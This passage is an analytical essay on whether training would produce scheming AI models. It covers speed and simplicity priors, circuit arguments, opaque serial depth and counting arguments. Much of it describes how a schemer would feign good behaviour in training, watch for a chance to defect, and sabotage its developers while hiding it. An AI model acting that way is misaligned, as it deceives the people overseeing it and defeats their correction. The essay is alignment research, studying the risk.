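Training can also do a search that takes a lot of computation in advance and store the results in a model's parameters. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned to play at a superhuman level from only the rules and games against itself. Both the rules and the learning algorithm have short descriptions, so in terms of Kolmogorov complexity the trained network contains little information beyond any random numbers used in training. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory is clearly missing something if it implies that AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

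Their replacement depends on the learner's computing power. They consider only models that can run within a given limit, and take the one that gives the shortest total description of the data. The information in that model is the data's "epiplexity", the structure that such a learner can extract. The rest is "time-bounded entropy", which looks random to the learner even if a short program produced it. A file of random passwords has high entropy but little epiplexity. A rough way to estimate epiplexity is to plot a network's prediction error during training and measure the area between the curve and its final level.

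The order of the data can matter too. Finzi and colleagues note that language models learn better from English text in its normal order than from reversed text, although both contain the same total information under classical information theory. As with the time-limited chain rule, one direction can be much harder than the other.

A learner with limited computing power may also need a longer program than the one that generated its data. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. We could predict any future state by running the rules if we had unlimited computing power. When we have too little for that, we can predict better by learning about the patterns that emerge, such as "gliders" that move across the grid, and what happens when they collide. These facts follow from the rules, but storing them makes the program longer.

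This also bears on Kirk's second assumption, that a model's world model might be little more than the laws of physics. Such a world model is short, but a model that has to predict what people will do can't simulate every particle. Limited computing power is therefore a reason to expect training to produce world models with ready-made concepts of people, coins and training. In such models, the aligned goal and the schemer's goal can both be pointers. Epiplexity doesn't determine which goal a model will pursue, because it measures how much structure a learner extracts, not how the learner uses it.

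### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Researchers have often estimated how many steps a search needs by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of determining whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition has three terms, such as "A or B or not C". Trying every combination of values takes about 2^n steps. The ETH is the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero.

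In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it. *The Exponential Time Refutation* gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as a polynomial factor times

2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, which contradicts the ETH and its stronger version (SETH). According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. Both results have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

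The saving grows very slowly with n. Even ignoring the constant hidden in the O, the exponent is about 0.66n when n is 2^100, and it falls to 0.13n only when n reaches about 2^10,000. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search for any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, and no computer's memory could hold a larger one. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's method but estimates that the improved version would still need about 2^(8.6 billion) variables to beat the best older algorithms on general 3-SAT. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), predicts that no version of the new algorithm will beat the technique behind practical 3-SAT solvers.

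The refutation removes the support for the conclusions of many theorems of the form "if the ETH is true, this search takes exponential time". Some of those conclusions are now known to be false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Vertex Cover and Independent Set, two standard problems about networks, among those that now have subexponential algorithms. Others may still be true. Fortnow notes that the result gives nothing new for the traveling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

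*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to a weaker assumption from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero, and the new algorithms don't contradict it. The paper also shows that many lower bounds still hold under this assumption, with slightly smaller exponents. For example, if n is a million and ε is 0.01, n^(1−ε) is about 871,000.

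The refutation also doesn't affect the factoring example or the results on one-way functions. Factoring methods much faster than exhaustive search already existed, and a one-way function has to resist polynomial-time algorithms but needn't take exponential time to invert. The factor of 2^L in Levin search comes from counting the procedure's steps, so it doesn't depend on the ETH. P versus NP is still open, and even a proof that P = NP might yield only an algorithm too slow to use. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP and doesn't expect to live to see a proof. A commenter objects that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months.

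The new result doesn't help find "the plan that scores best" at any realistic size. Fortnow reports that it gives a way to solve any problem whose answer can be guessed and checked in T steps, with a running time slightly below 2^T for very large T. But simulating a plan usually takes far more steps than the plan has bits. If the plan has 300 bits and its simulation takes a million steps, trying every plan takes about 2^320 steps, while 2^T is 2^1,000,000. Exhaustive search is therefore far faster than the new method, but 2^320 steps is still impossible to run.

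## Is the shorter program also the faster one?

Exhaustive search has a very short program and an enormous runtime, while a lookup table is long but fast. For a yes-or-no question about 30 bits of input, a table of all the answers fills 2^30 bits, about 134 megabytes, and answering takes a single lookup. If a 500-bit program can work out each answer by search, the table is two million times as long as the program and may be billions of times as fast.

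The table's Kolmogorov complexity is still only a little over 500 bits, because the short program can generate it. It is therefore ambiguous to call a fast model with a lot of stored knowledge "complex". The model may take gigabytes to store and still have a short description that would take too long to run.

A short program can also be fast, like one that prints a million zeros. Length and runtime have to trade off only among the best programs for a job, meaning those left after we discard any program that is both longer and slower than another. A trained network may be far from the best, so showing that a schemer has a shorter description than an aligned model doesn't show that the schemer is slower.

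### Measures that include runtime

In *Complexity in the Universe*, Charles Bennett defines an object's logical depth as the time its short descriptions take to run. Let P(x) be the universal prior of x, and P_t(x) the part of it from programs that finish within t steps. Then x is t deep with b bits of confidence if P_t(x)/P(x) is less than 2^−b. Nearly all of x's probability then comes from programs that run longer than t steps.

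A million zeros are shallow, because a short loop prints them quickly. A record of a million coin tosses is shallow too, because a program that contains the record is fast and no program is much shorter. The second million digits of π may be deep. A program that contains them is fast but about 3.3 million bits long, while a short program can produce them more slowly by computing two million digits and discarding the first half. Nobody has proved that these digits are deep, because nobody has ruled out a short program that is also fast.

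Bennett restated the definition in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012). An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that outputs it in fewer than d steps contains at least s bits of redundancy. The definition allows some spare bits because the shortest program might take centuries while one a few bits longer takes a second.

Under the "slow growth law" for depth, a fast process is unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. A 200-bit planner is too short to be very deep, so it can't quickly turn a shallow question into a very deep plan. If a model produces such plans quickly, the depth must already be in its weights, and a long training run can put it there.

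Logical depth measures runtime without penalizing it, whereas a speed prior gives a program less weight the longer it runs. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the speed prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* and describes a procedure that samples from it. One tosses a coin until it comes up heads and, if that takes i tosses, sets a budget of 2^i steps. One then runs a program whose bits come from further tosses, halving the budget whenever the program reads a new bit. A program that needs twice as many steps is half as likely to finish. Each extra bit of program divides the probability by four, because guessing the bit halves it and the smaller budget halves it again.

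*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) shows that this gives a program of L bits and t steps a weight of about 2^(−2L)/t. The paper also proposes a variant with weight 2^(−L)/t, which penalizes length and runtime at the same rates as Levin's Kt. Suppose program A has 100 bits and runs for 2^45 steps, while program B has 130 bits and runs for 2^10 steps.

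| Prior | Weight of A | Weight of B | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior, 2^−L | 2^−100 | 2^−130 | 2^30 to 1 for A |
| Variant speed prior, 2^−L/t | 2^−145 | 2^−140 | 32 to 1 for B |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior, 2^−2L/t | 2^−245 | 2^−270 | 2^25 to 1 for A |

Program B is 34 billion times faster than program A, but Schmidhuber's speed prior gives A a much higher probability because it penalizes length even more than the universal prior does. An author who appeals to "a speed prior" should therefore specify which one.

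Circuit size is a third criterion. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates without loops, and its size is the number of gates. Each gate runs once per input, so repeating an operation a thousand times takes a thousand copies of its gates, whereas a program can use a loop. A big lookup table also takes many gates. Circuit size therefore grows with both total computation and stored information.

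Circuit depth, in contrast, is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. It measures how long a computation takes when all steps that can run in parallel do. A lookup table is very fast by this measure. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, note that any function of n inputs has a circuit of depth n if the circuit can be exponentially large. To exclude giant tables, they count only circuits whose size is polynomial in the network's number of parameters.

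### Does a schemer need more compute or more parameters?

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger counts a schemer's reasoning about training as extra compute, not extra description, because the result exists only in its activations. An internally aligned model acts on its goal directly, and a corrigibly aligned one first follows a pointer to its goal. A schemer whose goal is gold coins has to work out that it should, for now, do what training rewards before it can start on the task. Hubinger considers speed the only respect in which schemers do worse.

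This reasoning could need parameters of its own, as Carlsmith suggests, because of how a network is structured. Suppose layers 30 to 40 contain the planner. A schemer uses them to conclude that it should do well in training, and then has to plan how to do well. Within a single pass, information can't return from layer 40 to layer 30, so the second round of planning needs another planner in the later layers. A Python program could use the same planner again with one more line. Hubinger's claim is right about programs, but in a single pass through a network, extra compute can require extra parameters.

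A model could avoid the extra step by permanently storing the conclusion "do well in training", but the stored conclusion would take up space much as a goal does. Carlsmith adds that SGD might keep the conclusion, since it produces the good behavior, and remove the goal that led to it, in which case the model would no longer be a schemer.

Carlsmith lists three kinds of extra reasoning that a schemer may have to do:

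- It has to decide to do well in training, which requires predicting what will happen to its goals if it does.
- It has to check whether the time has come to stop cooperating, without falling for traps.
- It may also sabotage its developers' work before then, which means planning the sabotage and covering it up.

The first may take little computation for a capable model. Carlsmith thinks the second could be much harder, like judging whether to start a coup in a state where the police watch everyone and stage fake opportunities. Sabotage is harder still, but optional. A spy on the Manhattan Project could work exactly as a loyal employee would, unless he also meant to sabotage the project.

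Carlsmith makes a rough estimate by imagining a network with 1,000 layers that can do at most 10,000 steps in a row on each input. If a schemer takes ten steps to decide to do well in training, it uses about 0.1% of them. Carlsmith estimates that a simpler goal saves at most a millionth of the parameters, or 0.0001%. The share of compute lost would be a thousand times the share of parameters saved, so Carlsmith tentatively concludes that the loss of speed matters more. The estimate is fragile because the share of compute lost rises to 1% if each step of reasoning needs a whole layer, but may fall almost to zero if the reasoning can run in parallel with work on the task. Carlsmith also thinks that both effects could be too small to make a difference in training.

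This comparison treats compute and parameters as resources that a model could use to earn more reward. If we treat speed as a prior instead, the same figures favor the schemer. Under the prior with weight 2^(−L)/t, running 0.1% longer adds a penalty of about 0.0014 bits, and running twice as long adds only one bit. To cancel its 40-bit advantage from the earlier pointer comparison, a schemer would have to run about a trillion times as long as an aligned model. Schmidhuber's prior favors the schemer even more, because it doubles that advantage to 80 bits. A speed prior is therefore a very weak defense against schemers unless their extra reasoning is enormous.

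### Could the smallest circuit hide an optimizer?

Choosing the smallest circuit outright is much stricter, because one unnecessary gate disqualifies a circuit. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked in *Open question* whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", an optimizer that solves the problem only because doing so serves its own goals, and that may stop when circumstances change.

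Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that solves a problem could not contain an optimizer that computes whether to predict well. If that part of a circuit always outputs "yes", we can replace it with a fixed "yes". The new circuit is smaller, solves the problem equally well and can never output "no" at that step. But this is hard to prove. The optimizer's computation may be so entangled with the useful computation, perhaps even encrypted, that no efficient procedure can separate them, so a smaller circuit could exist without anyone having a practical way to construct it.

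In 2019 Hubinger argued that the smallest circuit could be deceptive after all, given two assumptions. The construction goes as follows.

1. Take a varied set of tasks, such as "classify this image, given these training examples". Assume that the smallest circuit with an average score of at least B on the set works by learning: it searches for a good policy for the task at hand, then runs that policy.
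2. Assume that for at least one of the tasks, the policy it finds is deceptive.
3. Combine the tasks into one big task, which begins by drawing one of the original tasks at random.
4. The expected score on the big task equals the average score on the set. The same circuits therefore reach B on both, and the smallest of them is the same circuit.
5. When the big task draws the bad task, this circuit finds and runs the deceptive policy. So there is a single task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively.

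Even if the circuit itself contains no unnecessary reasoning, the policy it finds may contain some. The fastest way to search for policies doesn't necessarily find the fastest policy, since it might, for example, select for simple policies instead. Christiano's argument for cutting out unnecessary reasoning therefore applies to the circuit but not to what the circuit learns while running.

A commenter pointed out that the proof never uses any property of deception. If we replace "is deceptive" with "outputs a multiple of seven", every step still works. The proof doesn't use the assumption about search either. It shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has some property on one of them, then some single task also has a smallest circuit with that property. The converse is trivial, because a single task is a set of one. Hubinger agreed that the result was more general, and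 said the part about search was there to make the assumptions plausible.

The argument therefore depends on whether the smallest circuit would really learn, and whether it would learn something deceptive. Another commenter asked why the circuit wouldn't just store policies, since learning is what we do when we don't know the answer. Hubinger replied that a store of policies grows with every new task, while a learning procedure stays about the same size, so the learning circuit is smaller once there are enough tasks. In a later exchange, someone estimated when searching takes fewer gates than storing answers. A circuit can simulate t steps of a program with about t² gates, while a table may need exponentially many gates in the length of the input. The smallest circuit should therefore search if searching takes much less than exponential time, and store the answers if it takes more.

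I think the second assumption is weaker because it nearly assumes the conclusion. We can't infer much about neural networks directly from either result. Training isn't a search for the smallest circuit, and Christiano himself noted that almost all realistic learning methods are strongly biased toward simplicity, for example because they reuse weights in many places.

### Are the fewest parameters the simplest or the fastest?

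Hubinger doubts that developers could use a preference for speed against schemers, because it would make their models worse. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* supports this partly with a graph of test error for language models trained to translate. As the internal representation grows, the error falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The error peaks at about the size where the model first fits its training data almost perfectly. Hubinger assumes that a speed prior would choose the smallest model that fits the data. That model has the worst test error, so Hubinger concludes that speed generalizes badly and that real-world data follow a simplicity prior instead.

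But Carlsmith measures simplicity by how few parameters a model has. By that measure, the same graph would show that the simplest model that fits the data generalizes worst, which is the opposite of Hubinger's conclusion.

A dense network's parameter count is a reasonable measure of both its length and its computation, because the network uses every parameter on every token. Doubling the parameters doubles the numbers to store and roughly doubles the multiplications. In other designs, length and computation can vary separately. A network that applies the same weights repeatedly can compute for longer with no new parameters, so its parameter count measures its length but not its speed. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it can gain parameters without doing more computation per token. A model that writes a chain of thought runs the whole network again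 for each token, so a thousand tokens of reasoning take roughly a thousand times as much computation as one, with the same parameters.

Hubinger and Carlsmith also count different parameters. In Hubinger's graph, the size of the whole network varies, while Carlsmith asks how many of a network's parameters a particular algorithm takes up. A huge network can contain a simple algorithm and have most of its parameters left for other uses, so the graph doesn't test whether algorithms that are simple in Carlsmith's sense generalize well.

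It doesn't test the speed that matters for scheming either. A schemer's extra reasoning consists of steps that depend on each other, and widening a network adds hardly any room for such steps. The additional multiplications happen in parallel, and adding up twice as many numbers takes only one more step. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figures for Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bound on the number of consecutive operations per token rises from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter one, a factor of only 2.6.

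Double descent also occurs in models that do no reasoning. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces it with a linear model. If there are ten noisy data points and ten adjustable coefficients, usually only one setting of the coefficients fits every point, including the noise, and the resulting curve often swings wildly between points. With a hundred coefficients, infinitely many settings fit. Gradient descent from a start near zero then converges to the one with the smallest coefficients overall, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. This fit may be much smoother. The peak in test error occurs because only one fit is available, and it doesn't involve a penalty on runtime.

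The peak also depends on the training method. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent shouldn't appear with suitable regularization (extra pressure against overfitting). *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, moved the peak to larger networks in experiments on arithmetic with some wrong training answers. For some types of network, accuracy stopped improving with size.

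Hubinger anticipated part of this when asked what would change if double descent were easy to eliminate. Hubinger described double descent as evidence about inductive biases, not the problem itself, and predicted that it would disappear if models became available in order of simplicity. The linear example fits the underlying idea that larger models do better because more solutions are available and training tends to select good ones, but it doesn't show that those solutions are slow.

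A theorem by Filan and colleagues also contradicts the general claim that speed priors generalize badly. If a program can compute a sequence in polynomial time, a predictor that uses either of the two speed priors makes a number of errors that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. These priors generalize well partly because they also penalize program length. They aren't practical, because computing the 2^−L/t prior can take doubly exponential time. The theorem therefore shows that a runtime penalty needn't ruin prediction, but it doesn't give developers a training method.

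### How much can a model work out without writing it down?

If a model writes a chain of thought, its runtime can vary from one input to the next. Hubinger suggests that training for short chains would penalize average runtime. Scheming would then waste tokens on easy inputs, but its extra steps would be a small part of the total on hard inputs, where the model has to reason at length anyway. A schemer may not need to write those steps, though, if they fit into a single pass through the network.

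Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much of this unwritten reasoning is possible by "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest chain of operations between points that people can read, such as the tokens of a chain of thought. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, later layers can send information back to earlier ones only by writing a token. The Gemma 3 figures above are upper bounds on this depth, so they limit how much consecutive reasoning a model can do in its activations, but they easily allow ten steps.

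*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter rule for what counts as readable. The model must have learned the tokens from human-understandable data, and developers must not have added new kinds of output or turned the tokens into a code for the model's internal states. Under this rule, the opaque serial depth of models with public weights mostly follows their number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. The paper also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

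Unwritten reasoning depends on the number of tokens a model processes as well as on its depth. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt reports that recent models do better at math without a chain of thought if the prompt contains filler tokens or repeats the problem. The tests include 3,000 generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations each, and 907 mostly easy competition problems. Extra tokens give the network more places to compute in parallel, but no new parameters and almost no additional depth. A model can therefore do more unwritten reasoning than its parameter count or number of layers suggests.

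Some newer designs remove the bottleneck through "latent" reasoning, which feeds a model's internal state back into it instead of a written token. In *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026), using all the latent steps sometimes made models' answers worse, and stopping earlier improved accuracy on arithmetic while saving computation. Even so, Sheffield and colleagues expect such designs to be able to greatly increase opaque depth.

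Carlsmith's estimate would change if the model could reach the schemer's conclusion once and reuse it throughout. In a standard transformer, later tokens can reuse an unwritten conclusion only in layers above the one that reached it, so the first ten steps are lost on every token. A model that passed its internal state through the same 1,000 layers a thousand times could carry the conclusion along and lose only ten steps out of ten million. That is 0.0001%, the same as the share of parameters that Carlsmith thought a simpler goal might save.

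## Does counting possible goals show which ones training will produce?

The comparisons so far have mostly been between one schemer and one aligned model. But people often argue that training will probably produce a schemer simply because a schemer could have any of many goals. The number of possible goals doesn't support that conclusion without an estimate of how likely training is to produce each one, and most of the dispute is about those likelihoods.

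### The strict argument and the hazy one

Carlsmith illustrates the argument with a model that is rewarded during training for collecting gold coins within an episode, the stretch of activity over which it can earn reward.

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do well. It can want gold coins in the episode, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself.
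2. A schemer can want almost anything in the long term. Paperclips, staples and happiness all give it a reason to do well in training, provided that doing well really is a good way to gain power later.
3. So, of the models that do well in training, more are schemers than not.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doubts the last step. A cruder version is that most goals are bad, so training will produce a bad one. By the same reasoning, people would fail to build cars, because most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. They succeed because they don't arrange the parts at random. The strict argument partly avoids this mistake by counting only models that earn a high reward. But step four still treats all of those as equally likely, and SGD may favor one kind. Similarly, Bob may eat Mexican food because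 he prefers it, even if his city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one.

Training could favor non-schemers enough to produce one even if schemer goals were far more numerous. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal. If each step of SGD can at least halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps make up the difference, and training a very large model may take more than a million steps. However, a step helps make up the difference only if it favors non-schemers, for example because a schemer's extra reasoning slightly lowers its score. If both kinds of model earn the same reward on every example and nothing else about SGD favors either kind, more steps don't offset the majority.

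The version Carlsmith finds persuasive is the "hazy counting argument". There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn a high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training will avoid them. Carlsmith doesn't convert the number of ways into a probability, but he does treat it as evidence. For example, a model might also do well in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, and he gives this possibility hardly any weight because so few goals lead to it. He admits that the argument is "unprincipled and informal" and wonders whether it appeals to him partly because people around him take scheming seriously. Overall, he gives about a 25% probability that standard training would produce a schemer if the model is goal-directed, understands its own situation and has somewhat better than human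 abilities.

Carlsmith also reports a variant by Mark Xu that counts the things a model pursues. A powerful model pursues many things, most of them only as means to something else. Xu infers that, for any given objective, most models that pursue it do so as a means. This is true on average across objectives but can fail for a particular one. If every model has one final goal and nine intermediate ones, then nine-tenths of all goals are means, counting each model's goals separately. But training could make gold coins the final goal of nearly every model that pursues them.

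### Calling something simple because it is probable

Counting arguments easily turn into simplicity arguments. Carlsmith warns against "trivial simplicity", which is calling a hypothesis simple just because it is probable. Suppose one of a thousand people in a town is a murderer and each is equally likely to be guilty. "The murderer is a man" has a probability of about a half, so it takes about one bit of evidence to establish. "The murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" is less probable, so it takes more. If we call the first hypothesis simpler for that reason, we are only saying that it is more likely. Occam's razor is the claim that things which are simple in some independent sense are more likely, and it could be false.

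Someone who says that schemers' goals are simple may mean only that there are many such goals, so a random process easily lands on one. In the same sense, it is "simple" for gas molecules to spread evenly through a box, because nearly all their possible arrangements are close to even. It doesn't follow from the number of such goals that any particular schemer's goal has a short description.

If we confuse the two meanings, we count the same fact twice. Suppose there are 1,000 schemer goals for every other goal, all equally likely. Establishing that training produced a non-schemer then takes about 10 bits of evidence, and those 10 bits are the 1,000 to 1 ratio written as a logarithm. Someone who starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 and then adds that schemers are 10 bits simpler gets odds of about a million to one from a single assumption.

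### The same count says that networks can't generalize

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) uses the same steps to reach a conclusion known to be false. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function on inputs it hasn't seen, while one that overfits, memorizing its training data, can do almost anything on them. By this reasoning, there are more overfitting networks, so we should expect SGD to produce one.

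Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, which gives 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign an answer to every pair, or about 10^430,100,828. Writing down one of them takes about 179 megabytes. The training set had 992 problems, and about 10^430,096,561 functions get all of them right. Networks trained on this task still generalize, even though less than one in 10^184,000,000 of those functions gets more than half of the other answers right. Belrose and Pope report that this share was too small for their software to compute, but it can be calculated using logarithms.

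Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to do well on their training data and badly on other data. These networks had nearly perfect training accuracy and did no better than chance on new examples. Ordinary training avoids such networks, even though their parameters were often close to those of networks that generalize.

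Carlsmith replied in a comment that it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had tried training such networks. Learning that Bob once chose golf over the city's many movie theaters tells us little about where Bob eats. To infer that SGD avoids schemers because it avoids overfitting, we would have to name a property that generalizing networks share with non-schemers but not with schemers. Behaving the same way on training data and new data is not such a property, since a schemer pursues the same goal in both. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but to use it we would need to know whether schemers are simpler than non-schemers, which was the original question.

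Belrose and Pope also parody that argument. In their version, a network that overfits could give a constant answer to everything outside its training set, which seems simpler than adding. Carlsmith objected that fitting the training data and then switching to a different function isn't simple. This is correct if simplicity is measured by program length. A program that adds on the 992 training problems and answers 0 elsewhere has to identify those problems, and listing 992 random pairs takes about 18,000 bits.

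The parody refutes step four as a general rule. However, Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Rejecting an argument for schemers doesn't justify an estimate that low without evidence that training disfavors them.

### Indifferent between what?

Belrose and Pope say the faulty step is the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favor any. It works for the sides of a die because people make dice to land equally often on each side. It fails for all the angles at which a die could come to rest, since dice almost never end up balanced on a corner. And if we divide the outcomes into "it happens" and "it doesn't", the principle gives every event a probability of 50%.

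Bertrand's paradox is a geometric example of this difficulty. Someone draws an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draws a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The problem is to find how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

- Choose both ends at random on the circle. If we turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first end, the chord is longer when its other end falls between the other two corners. That is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.
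- Choose a random point on a random radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer when the point is in the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
- Choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The chord is longer when the midpoint is in an inner circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method treats some set of possibilities as equally likely, and the question doesn't specify which set. A May 2026 LessWrong post makes the same point about AI. To count goals, we first have to reduce a complicated mind to a goal, and the proportions we then see may come from the way we reduced it, just as Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on some maps because of how they flatten the globe.

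A commenter replied that even if we are unsure which space of goals is the right one, friendly goals take up a tiny part of nearly every candidate space. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments and compared it to counting genomes. Of all possible genomes that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, very few would give it legs, since most would produce little more than a blob of brain tissue. Evolution nevertheless produces legs easily. The author still thinks that counting provides some evidence, but weaker evidence the less the count reflects how training works.

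Assigning equal probabilities can be reasonable despite Bertrand's paradox. Carlsmith asked Belrose and Pope for the probability that one named person in a town of a thousand is its only murderer. One in a thousand seems a sensible first guess, even though nobody designed the town to make each resident equally likely to be the murderer. Anyone proposing an alternative to indifference has to explain why that guess is sensible and a similar one about AI goals isn't.

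The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the principle of indifference only to the variable that explains the others. If an AI's goal is a separate part that explains its behavior, then under this rule we can count goals but not input-output functions, so we could keep the argument for schemers and reject the parody. Belrose and Pope reply that networks are unlikely to have such a part. In their view, a network learns many rules for particular situations, and "goal" is a word people use to describe the resulting behavior.

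### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger replied that the parody counts each function once, when it should count programs. A function with a short program has many programs, because we can pad the short one with comments or other bits that do nothing.

We can redo the addition example this way, on a machine that reads coin tosses as its program. Suppose a program for addition takes 500 bits. Another program, of 100 bits, reads a complete table of 100 million answers from the coin tosses that follow and looks up every sum in it. A random table agrees with all 992 training answers with probability 19,999^−992, or about 2^−14,173. All the tables that fit the training data therefore have a combined weight of about 2^−14,273, while the addition program has a weight of 2^−500. There are as many tables as before, but each table's weight shrinks in proportion to their number, so the number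 cancels out. This count favors addition over random tables by a factor of about 2^13,773, so it correctly predicts that the learner won't memorize.

Belrose objected that this is no longer indifference, because giving short programs exponentially more weight is a substantial assumption. Hubinger replied that the weighting follows from treating 0 and 1 as equally likely each time the machine reads a bit. Both descriptions are accurate. The coin tosses give all stretches of tape of the same length equal probability, but the weighting also depends on which machine reads the tape, and being indifferent about functions gives the opposite prediction. As with Bertrand's chord, the result depends on what we choose to be indifferent about. Good generalization is a reason to prefer programs to functions here, but it doesn't show that program length is the right measure for goals.

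They agree on more than the argument suggests. Both would accept a calculation over a network's actual parameter settings, weighted by the distribution from which training draws its starting values. Hubinger thinks that nobody understands this space well enough to do the calculation. Belrose wouldn't call it a counting argument, because it doesn't rely on indifference. (Whether weights based on program length resemble it at all is a separate question.)

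Some participants also complained that Hubinger hadn't counted this way before. In the 2022 talk, Hubinger said there is essentially one internally aligned model, more corrigibly aligned ones, and a huge number of schemers, since a schemer can care about anything. This counts goals rather than parameter settings, and many parameter settings can give a network the same goal. Hubinger answered that the talk was simplified and that the real argument had always been about parameter settings.

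Steven Byrnes, in a comment under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argued that counting and simplicity are two views of the same prior. There are many more strings like "the goal is aardvark" and "the goal is abacus" than the one string "the goal is helpfulness". In terms of simplicity, "the goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness". The two views are connected, in his argument, because if a program stops after "the goal is", the machine takes whatever random bits come next as the goal.

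Suppose the part of a program before the goal takes L bits and each goal takes k more. A program that specifies helpfulness then has a weight of 2^−(L+k). Programs with the 2^k possible goals have a total weight of 2^k × 2^−(L+k) = 2^−L, the same weight as the L-bit string that leaves the goal open. If nearly all of these goals lead to scheming, adding up the goals and using the shorter string both give odds of about 2^k to 1 for a schemer. They are the same argument, so the second adds no evidence for the first.

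Byrnes's comment persuaded one reviewer to lower their rating of the essay from a "very grudging +9", given for its parody, to +1. The reviewer still asked what counting adds once we weight goals by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 60%. Someone answered that one multiplies the number of cases by their relative probability. That is correct, but the probabilities then have to come from something other than the count.

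The reviewer's best example was a video game agent that learned to go right instead of going to the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem. Astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted those levels, but they are more complicated than "go to the coin". Byrnes replied that this agent couldn't scheme. New data can rule out "go right" because an agent with that goal misses the coin. A capable schemer gives the right answer on the new data whatever its goal, so more varied training doesn't narrow down the possible goals. The disagreement therefore depends less on how to count goals than on whether the model can already scheme when its goal is settled in training.

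### Can the simplest member stand for the whole class?

Hubinger compares the simplest member of each class of models, which avoids adding up the probabilities of all the members. Carlsmith describes this as one way of approximating a class's total probability. It can give the wrong answer if one class has the simplest member but the other has many members that are only slightly longer.

Suppose an ad hoc code has one program of 20 bits for an aligned model and 2^15 programs of 30 bits for schemers, each with a different goal. Comparing only the simplest program of each kind gives odds of 1,024 to 1 for alignment, because the aligned program is 10 bits shorter. But the schemers' combined weight is 2^15 × 2^−30 = 2^−15, against 2^−20 for the aligned model, so the odds are 32 to 1 for a schemer. The first estimate is off by a factor of 2^15, the number of schemers, because it counts only one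 of them.

In the exchange over the parody, Hubinger relied on this possibility, assuming for the sake of argument that the simplest aligned objective was shorter than any deceptive one. A commenter pointed out that Hubinger had also assumed that only one non-deceptive objective does well in training, when there might be many, such as quantities that track reward almost perfectly. Hubinger agreed. An argument that adds up the deceptive objectives has to add up the non-deceptive ones too.

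The shortcut can only underestimate a class's weight, because a class weighs at least as much as its simplest member. For pointers into a world model, we can also limit the size of the underestimate. In the earlier comparison, the aligned model's pointer took 50 bits and the shortest pointer for a schemer took 10, which gave the schemer a 40-bit advantage. The weights of all pointers add up to at most 1, so the schemers' pointers together weigh between 2^−10 and 1. Counting every schemer therefore puts their advantage over that aligned model between 40 and 50 bits.

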